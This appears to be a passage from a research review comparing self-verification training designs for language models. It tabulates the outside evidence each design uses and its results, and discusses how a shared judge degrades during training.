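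The report says this phase speeds up convergence and improves generation, but it gives no figures for either effect. It also does not explain how the program decides whether a verdict is right. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), which covers an earlier version, describes a separate model that compares science and mathematics answers with reference answers. If that model also scores the verdicts, the new phase is tied to outside evidence.

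*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) switches to verification training on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for progress to stall. After a set number of generation steps, the same model trains to verify the answers it has just written. Both phases use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so an automatic check remains part of the process.

### Fresh evidence and short runs

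| Design | What enters from outside, and when | Longest reported training | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Trained Verification | Reference solutions while training the verifier; true answers in every generator reward | One iteration | 29.8% in single attempts without reference solutions, against 31.2% |
| R-Few | Human examples throughout training | 100 solver steps, with new questions every 10 | R-Zero, which also lacks the filter, scored 3.0 points lower on the 8B model |
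| Kimi K2 | Preference data at the start; checkable tasks during training | Not given | Not reported |
| Soft-SVeRL | Known labels throughout training | 100 steps | 55.1% by step 400 with all safeguards removed |
| Repaired image generator | Outside scores for 1 in 16 images after step 250 | One training run, repeated with five seeds | 44.9 on GenEval, against 54.4 for the simple version |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | Not specified for the verification phase | Not given | Not reported |

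The designs with measured gains all use evidence that the trained model cannot change. Chen and Pan's results suggest that this evidence must also cover the model's current outputs, since their frozen judge's accuracy on old images did not carry over to new ones. R-Few is a partial exception because its human examples do not evaluate the new questions or answers. However, its runs were short.

None of these experiments shows that a hybrid loop can keep improving indefinitely. Chen and Pan ran five rounds of updates with the method that failed, but did not run their repaired method through a similar series. Wu and Raghunathan did not test their stronger generator against a verifier retrained on the generator's new mistakes.

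Chen and Pan come closest to deliberately letting a judge deteriorate and tracking the consequences. Their shared judge became less accurate during training, and they measured how much worse the result was than in a matched run with a frozen judge. But they did not control how far the judge's accuracy fell. Rad et al. and Plesner et al. set error rates in advance, but for simulated test verdicts with no outside correction. A direct test of a hybrid design would weaken its judge to several chosen levels of discrimination, keep the amount of outside evidence the same, and find the level at which the model stops improving.
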